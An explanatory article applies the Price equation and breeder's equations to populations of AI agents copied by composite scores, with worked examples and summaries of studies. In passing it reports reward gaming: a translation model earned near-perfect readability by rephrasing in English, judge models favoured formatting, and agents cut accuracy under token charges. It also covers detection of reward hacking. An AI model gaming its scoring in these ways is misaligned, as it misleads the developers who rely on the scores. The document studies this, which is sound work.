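# What selection favors when AI agents are copied according to a composite score

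## What does it mean to copy agents according to a composite score?

An AI agent is a program, often a large language model with a prompt, some tools and a memory, that carries out tasks such as answering customers or repairing code. Anyone who has its files can copy it, exactly or with changes, and run the copy beside the original. Some developers use copying to improve agents without redesigning them by hand. They keep a population of agents, measure each one in several ways and combine the measurements into a single number called a composite score. They then make new agents from the high scorers and delete the low scorers. Over many rounds this amounts to a kind of breeding, and much of the theory that biologists and animal breeders developed for wild populations and herds also applies to it. The central question is whether the traits that spread also make agents useful.

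### The loop

A typical system works like this:

1. Start with a population of N agents that differ in some way.
2. Give every agent tasks and record several measurements of its work.
3. Combine each agent's measurements into one score, S.
4. Make new agents from the ones with high S. (Making a new agent from existing ones is called spawning.)
5. Change the copies a little, for instance by rewording their prompts.
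6. Remove agents with low S until N are left, and go back to step 2.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a very simple version of this process. Twenty agents running on the same language model each answer one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. They differ only in their system prompt, the instruction that the model reads before each problem. Every agent starts with a balance of 1,000 units and earns 100 for each answer. In one market, a wrong answer costs 500 units. In another, errors are free but each token of output (a word or part of a word) costs one unit. An agent whose balance falls below zero leaves the population. The program then picks a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors, has the language model rewrite the parent's prompt, and starts a new agent with the result. The agents never learn the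 payment rule, get no feedback and have no memory, so any adaptation has to come from the copying.

In another design, from *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026), each generation adds k children, made by merging parents, and removes k agents by rank. Agents earn their scores in matches against the current population, so the same strategy can score well in one generation and badly in the next.

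### One number from several measurements

A simple composite score, with each measurement rescaled to run from 0 to 1, would be

S = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.3 × speed + 0.2 × judge's rating

The weights are invented, but weighted sums are common. Google Cloud's guide for users of AlphaEvolve, its system for evolving programs, recommends a weighted sum as the simplest place to start (*Quantify the optimization target*). *Agent-GWO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evolves agents that each consist of a prompt and a set of sampling parameters. For tasks without an answer key, it scores each agent as 0.5 × logic + 0.2 × creativity + 0.3 × completeness. A language model supplies all three ratings, and the choice of weights is based on 200 human-labeled examples.

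Accuracy, the share of test tasks that the agent gets right, is the most solid part of the formula, but it still leaves a lot out. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed code changes by agents from 2024 and 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests, some for poor style and others because the change broke something else or did not fix the problem. The agents had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, no chance to respond to comments. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Some have tests so strict that correct fixes fail, and others have tests so thin that incomplete fixes pass.

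An average also doesn't show which tasks an agent can do. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen evolved agents with their starting agents, running each agent eight times on every task. Every evolved agent solved some tasks that its starting agent had never solved, but lost others that its starting agent had solved. One raised its average success rate by 5.2 percentage points while losing ten tasks.

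Speed measures how soon an agent finishes. An agent may be quick because it works efficiently or because it skips the checking, and both earn the same speed score. When Pilgrim's market charged for tokens, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Speed per attempt is also a poor guide to the total time or money a job takes, because a slow agent may need fewer attempts. Wang and colleagues found this with cost, which is closely related to speed. One evolved agent covered more of a set of banking tasks in four attempts than its predecessor had in eight, for less money overall.

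The judge's rating comes from a second language model that grades the agent's work. Designers add it to assess qualities that tests cannot measure, such as clarity. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted in markdown and one in plain prose. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. On a subset of 30 pairs, those four chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human readers. Three models leaned toward longer answers and one toward shorter ones. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have different preferences. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) collects earlier work which found that some judges overlooked faulty reasoning when the final answer was right, and that fake references could sway some judges.

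Adding the parts together creates a further problem, because a gain in one part can make up for a loss in another at a rate set by the weights. Under the formula above, an agent that gives up 12 points of accuracy scores 0.06 lower, but 20 extra points of speed make up the whole difference. The formula allows this trade even if its designer would never accept it. A Google Cloud guide advises keeping correctness out of the sum and using it as a gate, so that a wrong solution fails however fast it is. The same guide warns against using a language model's raw ratings as the live score, since they are noisy and soon gamed.

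### A score made of a judge's verdicts

In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead let a language-model judge supply the whole score. Their system, MADE, evolves solutions (such as a program, a text or a chart) rather than agents, but the cycle is the same. One model splits the user's request into yes-or-no requirements, such as whether a chart has a title. A creator model writes four candidate solutions. The judge marks each candidate 1 or 0 on each requirement and adds written comments. A candidate's fitness is a composite score with equal weights, the average of its marks, so meeting seven requirements out of ten gives 0.7. The best candidate passes unchanged into the next round, the top half become parents, and the creator fills the remaining places by revising the parents using the judge's comments.

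After three rounds on DevAI, a set of software development tasks, the share of requirements met had risen from 48.5% to 61.9%, while the share of tasks solved completely had fallen from 3.64% to 1.82%. The fall would match going from two solved tasks to one out of 55, so it may well be chance and is weak evidence. But the two figures could move in opposite directions, because an average gives a trivial requirement the same weight as one the program is useless without.

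### What a copy inherits

A child agent inherits only what the system copies from its parent. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides an agent into model, context, tools and architecture, and a system can copy any of these. *From Human Intent to In-Orbit Action* (2026) copies the weights, the numbers set by training, of small networks meant to run on satellites, so that each new network doesn't start from scratch. Systems built on large language models usually leave the weights unchanged and copy the text and code around the model: the prompt, written skills, the code that connects the model to its tools, and sometimes a file of memories.

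An agent's luck on a test does not pass to its copy. If twenty identical agents each have a 60% chance of getting any question right, and each answers 25 questions, the best of them will typically get about 19 right, or 76%. A copy of that agent would still have an expected score of 60%.

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) model an observed score as true quality, meaning the average over many repeated tests, plus noise that averages zero. They re-tested every intermediate version from sixteen runs of two methods for evolving prompts and skills on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They tested each version eight times per task, where the original runs had tested it once. The agents gained 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points by the original scores, but on the repeated tests the change was between −3.2 and +0.4 points. Each round had accepted whatever happened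 to score high, so the recorded scores rose while the agents stayed about the same or got slightly worse. The re-test covers only one benchmark, and selection would presumably be more effective on a less noisy one.

### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ in some trait (variation), the trait must correlate with how many descendants they leave (differential reproduction), and offspring must resemble their parents in that trait (heredity). These conditions don't require genes or living things. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies conditions of this kind to whole language models, with benchmark results as fitness and fine-tuning as one form of reproduction. Whether it matters that people set up the copying is a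 separate dispute.

The loop can meet all three conditions, and Pilgrim and colleagues designed theirs to do so. Rewriting the prompts keeps supplying variation, whereas exact copying alone would eventually fill the population with one type and leave nothing to select. Differential reproduction comes from bankruptcy and from choosing profitable agents as parents. Heredity comes from making each child's prompt a rewrite of its parent's. As a control, they also ran populations in which the program removed two agents per round at random and picked parents at random. Those populations had variation and heredity, but success did not affect which agents left descendants.

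Heredity is the condition that a designer can most easily take for granted. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, success rates ranged from 41.9% to 57.5% across a pool of 100 candidate skills. The loops copied text faithfully and kept some versions over others. But a single test run picked the better of two skills only 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Which version survived therefore depended mostly on luck, which the next generation could not inherit.

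### Score and contribution

Four invented agents illustrate the remaining terms. Each handles its own queue of customers, and S follows the formula above. V, an agent's true contribution, is how much the result the designers want would fall without that agent. In this example, V is the number of customers' problems per day that would go unsolved without the agent.

| Agent | Accuracy | Speed | Judge's rating | S | V | w |
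|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 10 | 0 |

Agent A is fast and writes polished replies, but many of them turn out to be wrong. Agent D is slower, and its customers rarely come back with the same complaint.

The last column is relative fitness, w, which is the number of descendants an agent has in the next generation divided by the population average. The system keeps A and B, duplicates each once, and deletes C and D. A and B therefore have two descendants each (counting themselves), the average is one, and w is 2 for them and 0 for the others. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses "relative fitness" for a strategy's score divided by the average score. Here w is calculated from descendants, so it need not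 be proportional to the score S.

Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. The average V is 6, and the four agents differ from it by −3, −1, 0 and +4. The variance is the average of the squares of these differences, which is 6.5. If it were zero, all the agents would have the same V, and selection among them could not change the average. Covariance measures whether two quantities go up and down together. To calculate it, we multiply each agent's difference from the average in one quantity by its difference in the other, then average the products. The covariance of w and S is +0.06 because agents with high scores leave more descendants. The covariance of w and V is −2 because the agents that leave descendants are the ones that contribute less.

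V is the hardest of these quantities to measure. The obvious method is to remove an agent and see what is lost, but *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this measure falls to zero when an identical clone can do the same work, which is a problem in a population made by copying. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) adds that when agents interact, no fixed number per agent is adequate, because an agent's contribution depends on which others are present. A common remedy is the Shapley value, which averages what an agent adds over all the teams it could join. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses it to divide credit within a team. If either of two clones can do a job worth 10, removal credits each with 0 and the Shapley value credits each with 5.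 The separate queues in the example avoid this difficulty, provided that each copy takes over a deleted agent's customers and does as well with them as its original did with its own.

On that assumption, the next generation consists of two As and two Bs. The average score has risen by 0.06, from 0.725 to 0.785, while the average contribution has fallen by 2, from 6 to 4. The system now solves a third fewer problems, even though it measured correctly, copied faithfully and kept its highest scorers. The two changes equal the two covariances, as the Price equation requires when copies are identical to their parents. The full equation includes another term for copies that differ.

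## How does the Price equation separate selection from changes in copying?

In the customer-service example, every copy was identical to its parent, so the averages could change only because some agents left more copies than others. Most systems also rewrite the copies, so an average can also change because copies differ from their parents. The Price equation splits the total change into these two parts.

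George Price was a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London. *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) applied the equation to genes, and a 1972 paper extended it to any measurable property and to groups nested inside a population. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (LaGatta, 2022) reports that Robertson had already found the covariance part independently in 1966, in work on dairy farming.

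### The derivation

For each agent in the current generation, z is the value of any numerical trait, such as V, and w is the agent's relative fitness. The average trait value of the agent's descendants is z′, and Δz = z′ − z is the change from parent to child. E( ) means the average over all agents in the current generation, including those that leave no descendants. The derivation below follows *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020).

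1. Find the average of the new generation. In a population of four, an agent with w = 2 accounts for two quarters of the next generation, and an agent with w = 0 for none of it. Weighting each family in this way gives a new average of E(wz′).
2. Subtract the old average. The change in mean z is E(wz′) − E(z).
3. Replace z′ with z + Δz. The change is now E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz).
4. Relative fitness averages 1 by definition, so multiplying E(z) by E(w) alters nothing. The change is E(wz) − E(w)E(z) + E(wΔz).
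5. The first two parts together are the covariance of w and z. (The earlier definition was the average of (w − 1) × (z − E(z)), and multiplying that out leaves the same expression.)

The result is

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

These steps assume nothing about genes, language models or how the system picks parents, but they do require every member of the new generation to have a parent in the old one. If a system merges two parents into one child, *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) allows assigning each parent a fraction of the child.

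### The two terms in words

The selection term, Cov(w, z), is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more descendants, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when the two are unrelated. Price gave an example without genes. If students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, and nobody's IQ changes during it, the covariance gives the difference in average IQ between the students who enrolled and those who passed.

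The transmission term, E(wΔz), is the average change from parent to child, weighted by each parent's number of descendants. A rewrite that would ruin an agent doesn't affect this average if the agent leaves no copies.

*The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) separates the selection and transmission terms using an example of three apples with quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A shopper picks the best one, so average quality rises from 0.5 in the shop to 0.9 in the basket, and the selection term is +0.4. If the shopper squeezes every apple before choosing, and squeezing lowers each apple's quality by 0.05, the apple in the basket has a quality of 0.85. The selection term is still +0.4, the transmission term is −0.05, and the total change is +0.35.

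The transmission term can be large even when the system copies every file perfectly. In the earlier example, twenty identical agents each had a 60% chance of getting any question right, and the luckiest scored 76%. Suppose the average score was exactly 60% and the system fills the whole next generation with copies of the luckiest agent. For the trait "test score", the selection term is +16 percentage points. The copies have an expected score of 60%, so the expected transmission term is −16 points and the expected total change is zero. A developer who looked only at which agents the system selected would wrongly conclude that the agents had improved by 16 points.

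### Four agents

In the next example, the score S combines two quantities. V is true contribution, as before, and R is polish, meaning how well an agent's replies are formatted and worded. Polish adds nothing to V, but the judge rewards it, and the designers have set S = V + 2R. The highest scorer gets two copies, the lowest gets none, and the other two get one each.

| Agent | V | R | S | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
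| A | 8 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Average | 5 | 2.25 | 9.5 | 1 |

The next generation is A, C, C and D. Each selection term is the covariance of w and the trait, calculated as before by averaging four products. A and D have exactly average fitness, so their products are zero and only B and C contribute.

| Trait | B's product | C's product | Selection term | New average |
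|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | −1 × 1 = −1 | 1 × −1 = −1 | −2 / 4 = −0.5 | 4.5 |
| R | −1 × −2.25 = 2.25 | 1 × 2.75 = 2.75 | 5 / 4 = +1.25 | 3.5 |
| S | −1 × −3.5 = 3.5 | 1 × 4.5 = 4.5 | 8 / 4 = +2.0 | 11.5 |

The mean score rises by 2.0 and mean polish by 1.25, while mean contribution falls by 0.5. Contribution falls even though it counts positively in the score, because the agent with the most polish contributes less than average and the agent with the least polish contributes more than average.

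Suppose the system also rewrites each copy's prompt, which adds 0.3 to every child's V. The transmission term is (1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.3) / 4 = 0.3. The total change in V is −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, so the average falls from 5 to 4.8. A developer who tested only the rewriting step would find that it improves agents, and one who watched the scores would see them rise by 2.3. Both would be correct, even though the population has become less useful. Separating the two terms shows that the loss comes from using the score to choose parents, not from the rewriting.

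Developers sometimes add a hand-written agent, which has no parent in the population. Frank describes an extension by Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009) for such cases. If newcomers make up a fraction p of the new generation, the two ordinary terms are multiplied by 1 − p, and a third term is added, equal to p times the difference between the newcomers' average and the old average. If a fifth agent with V = 10 joins the rewritten population, the change in mean V is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × (10 − 5) = +0.84. Average contribution rises only because of the newcomer, since selection and rewriting together still lower it.

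Frank also derives another way to divide the change, Cov(w, z′) + E(Δz), which uses the covariance of fitness with the children's trait values and leaves fitness out of the second term. For a parent without descendants, z′ has to be the value its copies would have had. Suppose that rewriting would do nothing for A, C and D but would add 2 points to the V of any copy of B. B leaves no copies, so the total change is still −0.5. In Price's form, selection contributes −0.5 and transmission contributes nothing. In the alternative form, selection contributes −1.0 and transmission contributes +0.5, because the second term includes an improvement that no living agent received. Frank sees uses for both. The alternative suits a developer who wants to know what a rewriting step does on average before choosing any parents. Price's form is better for finding out what happened to an actual population,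 which is the purpose here.

### Fisher's theorem

In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. Price (1972) wrote in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* that exactly what Fisher meant had long been a mystery.

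The Price equation gives a version of the theorem when the trait z is relative fitness, w. The selection term is then Cov(w, w), which is the variance of w. In the four-agent example, this variance is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. If each copy kept its parent's w as a fixed label, the labels in the new generation would be 1, 2, 2 and 1, averaging 1.5, which is 0.5 higher than before. A variance cannot be negative, so selection on its own never lowers mean fitness.

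Mean fitness can fall even when selection raises it. Suppose fitness is the number of copies an agent could expect if it competed against the original four. Selection raises the average by 0.5, but if sloppy rewriting lowers every child's fitness by 0.6, mean fitness drops by 0.1. In practice the children compete against one another, so their relative fitness averages 1 again by definition. The transmission term must then be exactly −0.5, even if the copies are perfect, because C's advantage is smaller in a population where half the agents are C. Price, whom LaGatta quotes, thought that most of the confusion came from readers who took Fisher to mean the total change, when he meant only the part due to natural selection.

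The theorem is also about fitness and no other trait. Whatever earns copies goes up under selection, but V can go either way.

### One round at a time

The selection term for V was −0.5 in the first round. It would be natural to expect another −0.5 in the second, and this would be wrong. Leave out the rewriting, keep the same score and the same copying rule, and settle ties arbitrarily:

| Round | Population afterwards | Mean V | Selection term |
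|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C, D | 5 | |
| 1 | A, C, C, D | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | A, C, C, C | 5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | C, C, C, C | 4 | −1.0 |

In the second round, the lowest scorer is D, which also contributes least, so removing it helps. In the third round, the lowest scorer is A, the best agent. The Price equation holds exactly in every row, but its value in one row does not determine its value in the next.

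To calculate the later rows, we needed to know who was in the population, how scores determined the number of copies, and that copies kept their parents' scores. The Price equation supplies none of this. Biologists call a description "dynamically sufficient" if it contains enough information to calculate one generation after another. Frank argues that sufficiency depends on the assumptions used, and that the Price equation can forecast as well as an ordinary genetic model if it is given the same assumptions. For AI agents, the necessary assumptions are often hard to supply because a language model does the rewriting and an agent's score may depend on which other agents are present.

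### The dispute over what it explains

Everyone in this dispute accepts that the Price equation is true. Matthijs van Veelen, an economist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to what people conclude from it. The equation is an identity that follows from definitions alone, so it holds for any two populations, whatever caused the difference between them. It does not model how anything works. In 2012 van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's remark that the way to win is to score one more goal than the other team. Van Veelen went further in *The problem with the price equation* (2020), arguing that the equation is so general that its terms are meaningless unless restrictive assumptions hold.

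The argument mainly concerns another way of writing the selection term. Price showed that Cov(w, z) equals the variance of z times the slope of the best straight line through a plot of fitness against the trait. In *The Generalized Price Equation*, van Veelen (2024) shows that there are many such equations, one for each statistical model of fitness that includes a constant and a linear term for the trait. All are identities, but they generally give different slopes. A slope is meaningful as a measure of the trait's effect on fitness only if the equation's model matches the process behind the data, so the choice of equation has to rest on ordinary statistical tests of which model fits.

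Among the four agents, the variance of V is 5 and its covariance with fitness is −0.5, so the slope of fitness on V is −0.1. If that slope were the effect of V, contributing one more point would give an agent 0.1 fewer copies, which is absurd because V adds to the score. If we instead fit fitness to V and R together, the slope is about +0.15 for V and about +0.45 for R. This second equation gives the same selection term for V, −0.5, as the sum of a gain of about 0.73 from V's own slope and a loss of about 1.23 because agents with high V tend to have low R. We can't tell from the arithmetic which equation is better, but we prefer the second because we know that the score includes both V and R.

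Small populations make it harder to tell whether a gene affects how many offspring its carriers have. Van Veelen gives the example of a population of two, in which the individual with a certain gene has two offspring and the other has none. The slope of offspring number on the gene is exactly 2, but two cases are far too few to show that the gene does anything. Having data on the entire population doesn't help, because the question is what the gene would do for the next carrier. The same problem arises in a generation of twenty agents with noisy scores. Gardner partly addresses chance by defining an individual's fitness as its average number of offspring over everything that could have happened, rather than the number it actually had. Someone must then estimate that average, for instance by repeating the tests.

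Gardner answers the football comparison by saying that the remark about scoring more goals is useful to a child learning the game, because it states the aim. The Price equation likewise defines what counts as selection in any population, which no particular model can do. Gardner does not claim that it predicts anything. The equation also does not assume that fitness changes linearly with a trait. The slope of the regression line of fitness on the trait, multiplied by the trait's variance, gives the right amount of change even when the line fits badly.

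Frank called the equation a mathematical tautology in 1995, but he doesn't regard that as a criticism. Much of mathematics consists of writing one quantity in different forms, and a new form is useful if it reveals a connection or makes a calculation easier. Frank also grants that the equation is the wrong tool for many problems. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that he now found the equation less useful than he had thought, because it did not distinguish the pressure of selection from the properties of the population.

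The argument continues in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, which develops the generalized equation to address a long disagreement about altruism. A commentary, *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, welcomes the added realism but points out that the new method doesn't predict the outcome of selection either.

For a population of agents, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. We can calculate the sum −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2 without a statistical model, and it shows whether the loss came from the choice of parents or from the rewriting. But van Veelen is right that explaining why the choice of parents lowered V requires a model of how the score works.

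### Uses in machine learning

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, treats parameters as traits and splits each step in the same way as a generation of evolution:

change in parameters = metric × force + bias + noise

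The selection term is the metric times the force. The force is the slope of performance against each parameter, and the metric rescales the step in each direction. In a population, the metric is the available variation, since selection cannot change a trait that is identical in every member. The bias comes from the transmission term and covers changes not caused by selection among the current variants. Most training adjusts one network instead of a population, so Frank lets the population shrink toward a single point, where the slope becomes the gradient, the direction in which performance improves fastest.

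Familiar methods differ in which parts of the law they use. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic method, estimates the force from small batches of data. Polyak's method adds momentum carried over from earlier steps, which counts as bias. Adam, a popular successor, adds a metric, and Newton's method uses a metric based on the curvature of the performance function. Frank presents the law as a mathematical structure rather than an empirical hypothesis. It makes the methods easier to compare, but by itself it is little help in predicting which one will train a better network.

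*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning, which trains a language model by making highly rewarded answers more probable. The population is all possible pairs of a prompt and an answer, and w is a pair's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The transmission term is zero for traits of the text, because a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model writes it. The term need not be zero for traits inside the model, because training can change how the model represents the same text.

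In one experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and only correct answers earned a reward. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end. The researchers estimated the selection terms from one set of answers and measured the change in behavior from another, and the final totals differed by less than 0.033. Because the equation is an identity, this agreement shows that sampling can estimate the terms accurately, not that the equation can forecast behavior. The researchers describe the equation as an accounting mechanism. A developer could still use it to detect that training is strengthening a habit nobody meant to reward.

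*PRICE-RL* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method for designing biological sequences such as proteins, uses the split to steer training. At each update, the selection part shifts probability among sequences that the system already proposes, and the transmission part moves it toward new ones. The method tracks the selection part's share of their combined size and adjusts it toward a target that depends on how rugged the reward landscape is. On a set of 149,361 protein variants, it tied with the search method AdaLead after 500 queries and beat it by 12.4% after 8,000.

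The ratio also serves as an alarm for reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the designers want. On a deliberately weak reward, the alarm went off in all 16 runs, on average 18.6 rounds before one based on the variance of the reward. This earlier warning is useful if the alarm does not also go off when the reward is sound, but a test on a weak reward cannot establish that. The ratio does not show the direction of each part. A similar ratio for V in the four-agent example would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or about 0.63, and it would be the same if selection had raised V by 0.5 instead of lowering it.

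## Which traits does a composite score make more common?

Which traits spread depends on how scores determine the number of copies. Under the simplest rule, an agent's number of copies is proportional to its score. The selection term of the Price equation then splits into one part for each measurement in the score. This holds even for traits that the score doesn't measure.

### From weights to traits

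Write the score as S = a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + …, where each m is a measurement and each a is its weight. Suppose that relative fitness rises in a straight line with the score, so that w = w₀ + cS for some constants w₀ and c. A constant has no covariance with anything, and the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances. For any trait z, therefore,

Cov(w, z) = c × [a₁Cov(m₁, z) + a₂Cov(m₂, z) + …]

Selection changes z even if z is not one of the measurements, as long as z varies together with something the score rewards. Biologists call this a correlated response.

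The four agents scored by S = V + 2R (contribution plus twice polish) have an average score of 9.5, so copying them in proportion to score makes c equal to 1/9.5. The variance of V is 5 and its covariance with R is −2.75. The contribution term in the score therefore raises average contribution by 5/9.5, while the polish term lowers it by (2 × 2.75)/9.5, so average contribution falls by about 0.05.

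Selection can also change a trait that nobody measures, such as the number of apologies in a typical reply. If A and B make 0 apologies, C makes 3 and D makes 1, the number of apologies has a covariance of −1.5 with contribution and +2.25 with polish. The average changes by (−1.5 + 2 × 2.25) / 9.5, rising from 1 apology to about 1.3.

Many systems instead keep the top scorers and delete the rest, so the number of copies doesn't rise in a straight line with score. The formula still works if the trait's average value changes in a straight line with score, with c as the slope of fitness on score. Otherwise it is an approximation, which can be poor in a small population. When the top scorer got two copies and the bottom scorer none, average contribution fell by 0.5, but the formula gives a fall of only 0.11.

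### Weight and spread

A measurement on which all agents do equally well cannot affect who gets copied, whatever its weight. If the measurements are uncorrelated, each one's influence on the score is its weight times its standard deviation. For example, a measurement with weight 0.2 and standard deviation 10 has an influence of 2, while one with weight 0.8 and standard deviation 1 has an influence of 0.8. In a score made up of these two, the measurement with the lower weight accounts for 86% of the variance.

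Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, describe the same problem in league tables. They imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If publications have a variance of 7 and the other two each have a variance of 1, publications account for 78% of the variance in the ratings. Giving all three the same variance helps, but if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and neither is correlated with publications, teaching is still almost three times as important as publications. In six real indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, the stated importance of a component often differed greatly from its actual importance. In most cases, correlations between the components meant that no set of non-negative weights could have produced the stated importance.

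An older measure, the effective weight, is the covariance of a weighted component with the whole score, divided by the variance of the score. Effective weights add up to 1. For the first group of customer-service agents, whose measurements all ran from 0 to 1, they are very different from the weights in the formula:

| Measurement | Weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation | Effective weight |
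|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.035 | −0.49 |
| Speed | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.076 | 1.13 |
| Judge's rating | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.026 | 0.36 |

Accuracy has the largest weight but varies little, and the accurate agents are slow, so keeping the two highest scorers lowers average accuracy from 0.80 to 0.75. Paruolo and colleagues object that an effective weight can be negative and so cannot be a share of the variance, and they prefer a measure that is never negative. But the sign is useful for predicting selection because it shows whether the average measurement will rise or fall.

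The same thing happens when developers train a single model on several rewards. GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to a prompt and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. In *MO-GRPO* (2025), Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues used GRPO to train small models to translate English into Japanese, adding together a reward for translation quality and a reward for readability. The readability reward varied more than the translation reward. For one model, based on Llama, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while translation quality fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model rephrased the text in English instead of translating it, and earned 0.99 for readability.

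Standardizing each reward, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, removes this effect of scale. A judge model rated the trained Llama model's translations better than the original's in 68.8% of comparisons with standardization, up from 35.6% without it. *GDPO* (2026) also standardizes rewards separately before adding them. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), a single reward supplies about 91% of the variance of the total.

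Standardizing rewards does not remove the correlations between them. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, tried to correct for these correlations by converting the rewards into uncorrelated components before applying the weights. This can make a reward's weight negative. With weights of 1 and 0.3, it happens to the reward with the smaller weight once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a math experiment where the two rewards were nearly identical, training lowered the reward for correct formatting from 0.67 to 0.13. In tests with three or four rewards for using software tools, the method raised the training reward but not accuracy on new problems. Olaleye and colleagues point out that the right correction depends on what a weight means. Correlations need no correction if a weight is the value of one unit of the raw reward.

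### What children inherit

So far the calculations give only the selection term, which equals the whole change if children are exact copies. Animal breeders cannot assume this, because a cow may give a lot of milk thanks to good feed, which her calves do not inherit. They use the breeder's equation:

response = h² × D

D is the difference between the trait's average among the chosen parents and its average in the population. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variance that comes from genetic differences of the kind that parents pass on. If agents are identical and their test scores differ only by luck, h² is zero, and so is the response to selection.

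With several traits, the equation becomes

response = G × β

or, written out for two traits,

change in trait 1 = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

change in trait 2 = G₂₁β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Here β₁ is the selection gradient on trait 1, the slope of relative fitness on that trait when the other trait is held fixed. G₁₁ is the heritable variance of trait 1, and G₁₂ (the same number as G₂₁) is the heritable covariance between the traits. *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* gives both forms of the equation. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* calls G₁₁β₁ the direct response of trait 1 and G₁₂β₂ its indirect response. Selection can favor a trait and still reduce it if the indirect response is negative and larger in magnitude than the direct response. *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution*, a study of red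 deer, describes G as deflecting the response away from the direction in which fitness would rise fastest.

When copies are exact and the rule is linear, G is the matrix of trait variances and covariances among the agents. The gradient is c times the weight for each measured trait and zero for each unmeasured trait. Multiplying G by the gradient gives the earlier formula.

The most famous example of a correlated response comes from silver foxes, which the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959, choosing parents only for tameness. Soubki and colleagues cite a 1999 account by Lyudmila Trut, who reported that spotted coats, floppy ears, curled tails and shorter, wider snouts appeared within a few generations. Tameness and floppy ears may share some genetic cause. But a trait can also become common by chance when a few animals leave most of the descendants, so these changes alone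 don't establish a heritable covariance.

The equation is less reliable for agents than for livestock. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* shows that the usual version depends on normally distributed genetic values, and there is no reason to expect a normal distribution among twenty prompts descended from one original. A developer can still estimate heritable covariances by comparing parents with their children, but only roughly.

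### A market that charged for tokens

If a market charges for tokens but not for errors, the selection gradient on accuracy is zero, so selection can affect accuracy only indirectly. Pilgrim and colleagues designed their arithmetic markets to produce this indirect effect.

They ran the two markets and the random-replacement control ten times each, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for every agent. The problems involved multiplying pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting the results. The researchers had turned off the model's separate thinking mode, so any working had to appear in the output that the second market charged for. These are the averages across runs:

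| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left | Share of largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

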